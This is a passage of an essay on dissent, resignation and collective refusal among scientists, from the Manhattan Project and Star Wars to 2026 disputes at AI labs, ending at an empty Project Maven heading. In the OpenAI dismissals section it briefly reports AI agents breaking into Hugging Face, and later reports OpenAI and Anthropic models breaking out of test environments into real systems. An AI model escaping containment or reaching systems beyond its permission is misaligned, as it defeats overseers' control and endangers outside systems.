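Delivering the petition would probably have made little difference. Szilard thought it was too late to dissuade the government, but he wanted scientists to put their moral opposition to bombing cities on record. Morrison and Milliken would expect someone who thinks an objection is futile to stay silent, but Szilard objected because he also cared about what people would later know. After the war, he wrote a satirical story in which he is tried for war crimes and offers the petition in his defense. The prosecutor asks for it to be struck from the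 record because Szilard let it go through Groves's organization instead of sending it directly to the president.

### Why the objections came from Chicago

Chicago's scientists had more free time than those at Los Alamos. Two other differences are harder to judge.

Chicago's protest was led by senior scientists whose reputations didn't depend on the project, so younger scientists who signed did so alongside prominent colleagues. According to Alice Kimball Smith's history *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), Franck had joined on the condition that he could present his views to top officials before they used the bomb. Szilard had persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, and had already taken his concerns to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.

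But Los Alamos had famous and independent scientists too. Niels Bohr, who advised the laboratory, met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 to argue for sharing information with other countries, including the Soviet Union. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. When Einstein suggested that they contact leading scientists abroad on their own, Bohr thought they should respect wartime secrecy. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi were on the Scientific Panel, so they helped make the recommendation that others might have opposed. Prestigious scientists therefore seem to encourage dissent only when they organize their colleagues, as Franck and Szilard did.

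Local leaders also affected how much their staff objected. Compton and Oppenheimer both advised using the bomb, but Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson, asked for the poll and passed on the petition, while Oppenheimer persuaded Teller to drop the petition. Compton's staff objected more than Oppenheimer's, but his tolerance gave them little influence, since he argued against them in the memo that accompanied their report.

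Oak Ridge provides a rough check on these explanations. Gest's chemistry group had moved there from Chicago in 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner brought the petition from Chicago in person. Dozens signed it, although by one account officers soon stopped it from circulating. Personal ties to the organizers may therefore have mattered as much as free time. There were too few laboratories, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each factor contributed.

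### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The nonprofits published their report in late August. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data covering only one week. How much outsiders could see was therefore already controversial about three weeks later, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

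OpenAI maintains that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes its first statement, of October 1, which accused the three fired employees of acting "outside established company procedures". The company later described a "pattern of misconduct". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader praised the three for their safety work but denied retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It promised to keep bringing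 in outside evaluators, and agreed with the three that people must be able to monitor what its models are doing.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They add that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, and says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that IT staff failed to remove it when she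 asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI brought METR in or that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The role of his conversations with METR in his dismissal is less clear. OpenAI's remark that the violations "went beyond" such work implies that the work was part of the problem, but Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. METR declined to comment.

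The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time and whether the company's real motive was to punish criticism. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no outside review of either account as of October 11, and noted that OpenAI had not answered when asked which policies the three broke. Nearly two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still relied on the company's October 9 statement and the researchers' denials.

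### What colleagues can infer

For a colleague who knows only these statements, the company's vagueness is weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thought there was a 20% chance of retaliation before she heard the explanation. Suppose also that a company that was retaliating would be vague 90% of the time, and that a company with a good reason would be vague 75% of the time, to protect its secrets and avoid a lawsuit. By Bayes' rule, the chance of retaliation after a vague explanation is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75), or about 23%.

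Other evidence is more informative but mixed. All three researchers had posted in September about safety or about pacing AI development. But the three write that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter on the same subject, so publicly supporting a slower pace can't have been enough to get someone fired. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. The embarrassment could be a motive for retaliation, but the investigation also gave them unusual access to sensitive information and many chances to mishandle it.

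In 2024, OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. When Woo and Palazzolo reported this in The Information, it wasn't clear what the fired employees had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. The firings resemble the events of 2026, possibly because OpenAI has a habit of punishing critics, or because safety researchers, who talk to outsiders more than most staff, break confidentiality rules more often.

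An employee who thinks there is even a one in five chance of losing her job for talking frankly to an evaluator may decide to say less. OpenAI didn't name the rule that each researcher broke, so a cautious employee will avoid everything the three are known to have done, including close work with METR, which OpenAI says it wants to continue.

OpenAI could therefore be right about the misconduct and still have silenced people who did nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral, say their former coworkers are already afraid to speak, but nobody has independently measured the effect. The three asked OpenAI to publish its rules for talking to outside evaluators, which could reduce the uncertainty without revealing any secrets. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, but it had already promised in September to give evaluators more access, so agreeing with that part of the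 letter committed it to nothing new.

### When objections change a decision

One objection did change the plan for the atomic bomb. Groves's target committee had listed Kyoto, but Stimson vetoed it because of its cultural importance, and Nagasaki took its place. Stimson had the authority to insist and left the rest of the plan alone, whereas the Chicago scientists lacked that authority and wanted to change the whole approach.

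High rank doesn't ensure that an objection succeeds, though. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, was a member of the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to attack without warning. According to Smith, as quoted by Gest, he also met Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question carefully. Unlike Szilard, Bard could reach the president, but the government didn't need his consent.

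Morton Thiokol's engineers were much less senior but came closer to succeeding. NASA's George Hardy had said he would not launch Challenger against the company's advice, so the engineers' objection would have stopped the launch if their managers had stood by it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in a similar position when it asks for a delay, because it can halt a release.

Leaders also find some objections easier to accept than others. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), the management scholar Ethan Burris found that managers were less likely to back employees who challenged existing practice than those who suggested ways to support it, and that they rated the challengers as worse performers. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks a whole project is wrong, but it suggests that a request for one more test is more likely to succeed than a request to cancel the release,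 even when both come from the same worry.

The engineer with the unfinished tests has much more influence if the company needs her signature to release the model. Her director then has to give her the extra week, persuade her or openly overrule her. If he can ask a colleague to sign instead, he can thank her for her concerns, file her memo and release the model on schedule. The memo might still help investigators after an accident, if the company lets them see it.

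## Resigning and going public

If the director files away the engineer's memo and releases the model on schedule, the engineer can still resign, but she has to decide what to say about it.

If she leaves quietly, she loses her job but probably keeps a good reference. Her colleagues may assume she found a better job. If she announces that she left because the release was unsafe, people learn that someone with inside knowledge found it unacceptable, but they have only her word that it was unsafe. Future employers may also decide she is trouble.

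She could also disclose evidence, for example by giving a regulator the log that shows which tests never ran. The regulator could then check her claim without relying on her word. Disclosing evidence is usually the riskiest choice legally, because the log belongs to the company and whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. But she doesn't have to resign to do it, and a regulator may learn more from someone who still works there.

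### Joseph Rotblat's silence

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly because security officers gave him little choice. A Polish physicist, he had begun research on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939, under James Chadwick. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he came to think that a bomb might deter Hitler, although the idea tormented him from the start. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944.

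That March, General Leslie Groves came to dinner at Chadwick's house. As Rotblat remembered it, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Niels Bohr also told Rotblat he feared an arms race between East and West. Yet Rotblat stayed another nine months. Shortly before his death in 2005, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked him but hadn't made him leave. He decided to go when he heard that American intelligence officers in Strasbourg had found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project.

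When Chadwick relayed Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat proved that agents had invented some of the conversations in the file, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. The chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. A box containing his research notes and letters then disappeared on the train to New York.

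Rotblat's cover story, that he was worried about his wife, was believable because it was partly true. Tola had been too ill to leave Warsaw with him in August 1939, and her last letter came that December. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her.

Even Rotblat's group leader apparently never learned why he had left. According to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), Rotblat worked in the cyclotron group of Robert Wilson, who later said he had known of nobody who left.

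Brown, Rotblat's biographer, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the account Rotblat published 40 years later, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of that account. He left one weapons project but at first stayed in the field, returning to nuclear physics in Liverpool, where Chadwick valued what he had learned at Los Alamos.

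He gave it up after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, moved into medical physics, and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. By then his departure had become famous and had probably helped his campaign, but it could not help Wilson decide what to do in the spring of 1945.

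Rotblat's career suffered mostly because he changed fields. Chadwick, who wanted to keep him in nuclear physics, told him he would never become a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, if he took a post at a London medical college. Rotblat took it, and the society elected him only when he was 86.

### David Parnas and the missile shield

Computer scientist David Parnas had much more freedom to explain himself. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that critics called Star Wars. Its planners imagined a system of sensors and weapons, some in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles just after launch, in space, and as the warheads fell. Some of these stages of flight would last only minutes or seconds, so computers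 would have to run most of the battle.

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked on software for Navy aircraft. In 1985, the Pentagon office in charge of SDI offered him $1,000 a day to join a panel on battle computing (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). He attended the first meeting, thought about the problem, and resigned on June 28. He sent eight short essays with his letter, explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software.

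The essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begin with how software differs from most other engineering. In a traditional machine, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can test it at some points and infer how it will behave in between. A program has a vast number of separate states, too many to test, and it can work perfectly in one and fail completely in the next. Large programs become reliable mainly because people use them, find the errors and fix them. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers to ships by helicopter to make such fixes, and that he had seen debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam.

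SDI's software could not improve in this way, for several reasons:

- Nobody could test the whole system realistically before a nuclear attack.
- The attack would be over before programmers could correct an error.
- The software would depend on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of the battle.
- Computers, sensors and communication links would fail in unpredictable patterns, because the enemy would be attacking them too.

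Parnas also considered ways computer science might solve the problem. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered fewer than 500 lines of code. Longer proofs wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust. The artificial intelligence of the time mostly copied rules of thumb from human experts, and there were no experts in fighting this kind of war. He concluded that he could not build the system himself even with unlimited resources.

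He argued only that nobody could ever be confident the shield would work, not that it would fail. This was still a serious objection to Reagan's plan, because a country that doubted its shield would want to keep its nuclear weapons.

Commander James Offutt, the official who received the letter, agreed that existing programming methods probably weren't reliable enough. But he said the panel's job was to look for better ones, and that simulations could provide realistic tests. Another panel member, Charles Seitz, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that he wasn't convinced either way.

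The panel finished its work without Parnas and thanked him in its report. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software could be built with technology that could exist within several years. But it called battle management and communications the "paramount strategic defense problem". It warned that designing the weapons before the software might make reliable software impossible at any price. It preferred a system of loosely connected parts, so that engineers could test a few of them and infer how the whole would perform.

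This was a good but incomplete reply to the objection about testing. The parts might work well in separate tests and still fail together in an attack designed to disable many of them at once. The panel was also judging an easier goal than Reagan's. It expected the first systems to stop enough warheads that Soviet planners couldn't count on success, not to be nearly perfect. Its conclusion could therefore have been right even if Parnas was right about Reagan's goal.

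Parnas found that many people in the defense establishment had left the question of what was best for peace and security to others. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that SDI officers saw their job as getting more money for the program and thought some higher authority should answer that question. Scientists who didn't believe in Reagan's version of SDI told him it was good for their laboratories, so they seem to have been looking after their budgets rather than deferring.

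Going public harmed Parnas less than he had feared. He expected to lose all his military contracts immediately but didn't, and he later decided he didn't want any more from the American military. He also had a university job that didn't depend on SDI. He didn't have to reveal any secrets, because the panel's discussions were unclassified and other computer scientists could check his reasoning for themselves.

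That December, Parnas testified to a congressional committee, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985). Congress had already been cutting SDI's budget requests before he resigned, so it's hard to tell how much difference he made. The program continued until 1993, when the defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" after the United States had spent more than $30 billion on it (*Ballistic Missile Defense*, 1993). The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the program's end doesn't prove that Parnas was right about the software.

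### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He objected to the whole race to build AI that can improve itself, whereas Caitlin Kalinowski had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year over one contract with the Pentagon.

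Coxon thought staff at the two companies carried on for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his view, understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, few people at either company are leaving the moral decision to leadership, because many at OpenAI haven't really considered it and many at Anthropic have considered it and agree with their leaders. Leo Gao similarly guessed that most of his colleagues at OpenAI don't take extinction seriously. Coxon's description of Anthropic is based on a much shorter stay than his description of OpenAI.

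Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. He urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticizing. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, that criticism could have put his OpenAI equity at risk. His willingness to give up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

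Several colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the time called for extreme caution. On September 13, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had called for slowing down without halting training.

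Hubinger and Coxon seem to have similar fears, but Hubinger stayed. They disagree about whether working at a relatively careful lab reduces the danger more than it adds to it. Better information about the models might not settle the question, since much depends on how competitors and governments would react.

Critics pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic only briefly (six weeks, according to some) and had never worked on alignment. Some also suspected a coordinated campaign, because The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. As paddo notes, people who resign with a message often arrange press coverage in advance, and the coverage had no bearing on whether his colleagues agreed with him. A stronger criticism comes from Coxon's interview with Mills, in which he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but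 feared it would have to cut corners later. His posts therefore made a prediction about Anthropic but gave no example of it behaving badly.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI in 2024. In paddo's view, Coxon's message spread because his colleagues confirmed it, but the timing also helped. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

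Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists several of their ideas. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it hasn't become law.

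House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. Lieu and Sanders were already working on AI legislation before Coxon resigned. He drew more attention to these efforts than almost anyone could have expected, but nobody can show that he caused them.

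### Is Coxon a whistleblower?

The headline of Mills's article calls Coxon a whistleblower. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's widely used definition, from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), covers former as well as current members of an organization, and practices that are immoral but legal. Coxon had just left, thought the race was immoral, and told the public, which includes legislators. He fits the definition if an opinion about a well-known practice counts as a report.

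But everyone already knew that the labs were competing to build more powerful AI, and some of their leaders had spoken openly about extinction. His remark about what executives say in private came closest to revealing something hidden, but he named no one and provided no documents. He is better described as someone who resigned in protest. Parnas isn't a whistleblower in the strict sense either, because he publicized an argument rather than a secret.

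The word leads people to expect hidden misconduct. They will find none in Coxon's posts, and may wrongly dismiss the rest of what he wrote. An engineer might also hear of the praise he received and assume she could disclose a confidential test log just as safely, though the legal risks are completely different.

### Who reports wrongdoing

Near and Miceli studied whistleblowers for decades, partly through surveys of US federal employees. In 1992, about half of the federal employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity said they had reported it, mostly to someone inside the government. This is a much larger share than the 9% of students who reported the unethical study in the Dutch experiment. But the employees were describing their own behavior, and telling a supervisor counted as a report.

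Near and Miceli found that whistleblowers tended to be well educated and good at their jobs, and often held fairly senior positions. So they are usually not bitter or marginal employees, and their employers have more to lose by driving them out.

The best-known evidence on fraud in large companies comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who studied all 216 reported cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), found that employees had revealed only 19% of the frauds, though this was more than industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6%).

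These percentages describe only frauds that somebody discovered. If thousands of employees knew about frauds that never came out, the true share that employees expose would be much lower. The sample also leaves out cases where an employee told a manager and the company stopped the fraud before outsiders noticed. Unsafe AI releases may be even harder for outsiders to discover, because there are no published accounts to audit and the harm may come much later or never.

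To explain why some people report wrongdoing and others don't, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argued in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that reporting a colleague involves a tradeoff between fairness and loyalty. In their first study, people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report unethical behavior in imagined situations. In other studies, people who first wrote a short essay on the importance of fairness were more willing to report than those who wrote about loyalty. This also happened in an online marketplace, where participants could report another worker's poor work. These studies are good evidence that values affect small decisions, but reporting an anonymous stranger online is much easier than reporting a friend on the same team.

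The same three researchers later analyzed a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees. Chicago Booth Review reports that moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal, satisfaction with recognition and rewards, or feelings about the employer. The researchers found much the same in a second survey, of 150 people in many professions, who also overestimated the influence of organizational factors (Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*).

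These findings don't show that organizations hardly matter. People answered the questions about values and reporting at the same time, so some may have come to see themselves as principled because they had reported something. Fear may also have little effect on people who report minor waste to a supervisor but a large effect on those who consider telling a journalist about a dangerous product.

Loyalty doesn't always favor silence, either. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers also have to choose between loyalties, such as to their team and to a wider group. A conflict between loyalties fits AI labs better than one between fairness and loyalty, because nobody in the dispute over Coxon's posts was accused of cheating. Coxon invoked a wider group, everyone whose life the labs might be risking, while an engineer who keeps quiet may be loyal to her team.

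### What happens to whistleblowers

Published estimates of retaliation vary widely, mainly because researchers study different people. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues examined, 82% of the employees whose names became public said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a US Merit Systems Protection Board study based on a survey of federal employees, reported that about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report had experienced threats or reprisals. The proportion was about the same in 1992 and 2010.

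The higher figure comes from people who exposed major frauds at large companies and were publicly named. This sample excludes employees whose bosses thanked them and fixed the problem, and those who reported anonymously and kept their jobs. Studies of famous whistleblowers therefore make reporting look more dangerous than it usually is.

The federal figure could be too low, because employees who had lost their jobs were no longer there to answer the survey. Federal employees also have legal protections that many private employees lack. Both figures depend on what whistleblowers believed, and a manager may have had another reason for a bad review.

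An engineer who reports the missing tests to her director's superior is probably in a position closer to that of the federal employees. If she gives the test log to a newspaper under her own name, her position is closer to that of the people in the fraud cases, and 82% may be the better estimate of her risk of reprisal. Even a one in three chance of reprisal is enough to keep many people quiet, especially if their visa depends on the job.

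### Will someone less careful take over?

Colleagues may tell an engineer who is thinking of resigning that the company will replace her with someone who cares less. The three departures seem to support this argument, since none of them stopped the project. Los Alamos tested its bomb less than seven months after Rotblat sailed for England.

But the objection holds only if the person who leaves could have made the work safer. Rotblat, a physicist in the cyclotron group, had no say in how the Army would use the bomb, so it made little difference whether his replacement had a conscience. Much the same is true of Coxon, whose job was to help make models more capable. Anthropic may replace him with someone less worried about AI, but the new researcher will probably build a similar model.

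Parnas had more to lose by leaving, because his panel was about to advise the Pentagon on the question that worried him. If he had stayed, he might have persuaded the others to be more cautious or added a dissent to their report. The members who remained still treated software as the hardest part of SDI and proposed a design that would be easier to test. After resigning, Parnas also reached Congress and the newspapers, which would probably have paid less attention to an unhappy panel member.

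For a safety tester, the objection is more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that her company will try to release a dangerous model in the next year. She would have a 10% chance of stopping it, and her replacement would have a 4% chance. The risk of a dangerous release is then 4.5% if she stays and 4.8% if she leaves. Suppose also that a public resignation might lead to a new rule that would halve the remaining risk to 2.4%. Leaving reduces the overall risk only if the chance of getting that rule is greater than 0.3/2.4, or one in eight. That is a lot to hope for from one resignation, given that Coxon's 169 million views haven't yet led to a law.

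For someone in Coxon's position, the same calculation instead favors leaving. If neither he nor his replacement has any real chance of stopping a release, even a tiny chance of changing the law is enough to justify resigning. The calculation leaves out the possibility that his work adds to the danger, which would be a further reason to go, and the influence on colleagues that he would lose by leaving. A lab could lose most of its internal critics this way even if each of them had a good reason to go.

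Refusing work can also be wrong when the work protects people. Parnas said he would never work on nuclear weapons, but he thought that in some circumstances refusing to work on weapons could leave the world to its worst enemies. An engineer who finds security flaws before criminals do is in a similar position, and she should worry more about who would replace her than someone who trains larger models should.

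The engineer with the unfinished tests therefore has a better reason to stay than Coxon had, if somebody acts on what she finds. If her director overrules her every time, she is no more likely than her replacement to stop a dangerous release, so she no longer has that reason to stay. She could still send the log to a regulator before she leaves.

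## Collective refusal and the bargaining power of skilled staff

If the engineer resigns over the missing tests, her director can ask a colleague to sign, but he has nobody to ask if all ten people who know how to run the tests refuse together.

### Why numbers help

Staff who object together share the risk of being fired. Suppose a company would fire at most five people over a dispute, because losing more would delay its next model. Someone who objects alone will probably lose her job. If 200 people object and the company picks five at random, each has a 2.5% chance of dismissal. Real companies don't pick at random, so the organizers are still at risk, but everyone else is much safer than they would be objecting alone.

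People are also more willing to refuse when they know that others will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person. In his model, the first of the ten testers might refuse whatever the others do, the second if at least one other person has, the third if at least two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first refusal would bring in the second tester, then the third, until all ten had refused. If the second tester were slightly more cautious and also waited for two others, only the first would refuse. The director would conclude that he had one difficult employee, although the team's opinions would be almost the same as when all ten refused.

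The testers could avoid this by talking first. Each needs to know both that the others are worried and that the others know she is worried too, since otherwise they may all wait for one another. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and a public letter is an easy way to create it.

Finally, a group is harder to replace than one person. A company can usually replace one specialist in a few months, but if half of its experienced people leave at once, there may not be enough good candidates anywhere. OpenAI's staff had this advantage in November 2023, when more than nine in ten threatened to leave.

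Collective refusal gives skilled staff bargaining power only when leaders need their work for the particular thing they object to. For example, physicists who refuse to build a bomb can't stop their government from borrowing one from another country.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

Scientists and engineers tried collective refusal or protest in three well-known cases before 2026:

| Case | Demand | Numbers | Source of leverage | Result |
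|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | No nuclear weapons for West Germany | 18 leading scientists | The country had few other nuclear experts of their rank | The government promised not to build nuclear weapons, but trained its forces to use American ones |
| Pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), 1985–86 | An end to the missile shield program | 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students by May 1986 | Scientific prestige | The program continued with less money than President Reagan wanted |
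| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone project | Thousands of signers and several resignations | Scarce AI skills and bad publicity | Google withdrew, and other companies took over the work |

In 1956 West Germany's new defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the army. That November, physicists who advised the government on nuclear energy wrote to him privately that none of them would help produce such weapons, and that they would speak publicly if the government planned to acquire them. Strauss met them in January, shouted at them and threatened them with the law against treason. He also assured them that the government didn't want nuclear weapons under purely national control. Several of the physicists thought they had done enough and should stay out of politics.

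On April 5, 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery. This angered the physicists so much that most of those who had been reluctant joined a public statement a week later. The signers included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. The English text, the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, says that one tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. The signers urged West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons and declared that they would not help make, test or use any.

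Adenauer insisted that the scientists were meddling in things they didn't understand, according to The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957). He had a point about their advice, because whether a small country is safer without nuclear weapons is a political question. But they didn't need foreign policy expertise to decide what they would work on.

The government also found a physicist to argue against them. *Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011), a German history of the declaration, describes a pamphlet by Pascual Jordan with a print run of 100,000. Jordan claimed that physicists were on average less qualified to judge the issue than citizens who read a daily newspaper. This argument also weakened his own authority, since he was a physicist himself. Adenauer's party gave him a promising place on its candidate list for the September election, which it won easily.

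Five days after the declaration, Adenauer met five of the signers. In a joint statement, they said that West Germany would not produce its own nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask scientists to help. Adenauer gave up very little, because he had already renounced production in an international treaty and nobody had asked the eighteen signers to build anything. In early May, his government secretly agreed to equip its forces with launchers for American warheads. By 1963 the army had missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads, though the United States kept control of the warheads. The physicists could not prevent this by refusing to build a German bomb, because the American warheads already existed.

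The eighteen found it unusually easy to organize. Lorenz reports that all but two had worked together on Germany's wartime uranium project, and that many were friends or sat on the same committees. They could learn each other's views with a few telephone calls. The book's English abstract, *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011), argues that moral responsibility was only one of several motives, and that the declaration mostly helped its signers by making them more prominent. Mixed motives don't make a refusal less effective. But the signers were already too eminent to punish easily, and young, unknown staff can't expect the same treatment.

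### The pledge against Star Wars

While the Pentagon's panel on missile defense software worked without David Parnas, many university scientists decided not to take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) at all. Physicists at Cornell began collecting signatures in June 1985. Their petition said that the program and its political acceptance "depend crucially" on individual scientists and engineers, as Physics Today reported. The signers pledged not to seek or accept SDI money. The American Physical Society reproduces a version that also argued that prestigious universities would give the program legitimacy by taking part.

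By the fall, 53 of 73 physicists at the University of Illinois and 42 of 56 at Princeton had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today and the news report *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. By the following May, majorities in 59 physics departments had signed.

The pledge did less well among people whose work SDI needed more. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the department's faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories usually couldn't choose who paid for their work, so for some of them signing the pledge would have amounted to promising to resign. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* describes a letter that a dozen scientists wrote for these laboratories instead. Its signers asked Congress to limit the program but did not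 pledge to refuse work.

SDI officials were therefore not very worried. One of them, Simon Worden, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic science, and thought that only a small percentage of engineers and other technical people had signed. Another, Dwight Duston, told The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (1985) that his office didn't get excited about "two or three universities that don't like what we're doing". He was more impressed that around three thousand academics had asked for money.

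Professors who signed put their Pentagon funding at risk, but most could manage without it. A senior Pentagon official told the Senate that he didn't want to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Professors with permanent jobs could apply to other agencies, but a young engineer at a weapons laboratory had no such protection.

Congress cut SDI's budget request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. In *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Scribner attributes such cuts to doubts about the technology and to anger at the administration for reinterpreting a treaty that limited missile defenses. The pledge may have added to the doubts, since thousands of scientists were publicly turning down money. But it didn't create a shortage of researchers. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles reports that even at Cornell, an electrical engineer was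 using SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI, paid a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen physicists. The physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, so a majority shared the signers' opposition. But 77% supported basic laboratory research on it. Many apparently opposed building the shield but thought their colleagues could reasonably study it, which made a complete boycott harder to maintain.

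### Project Maven and what happened next

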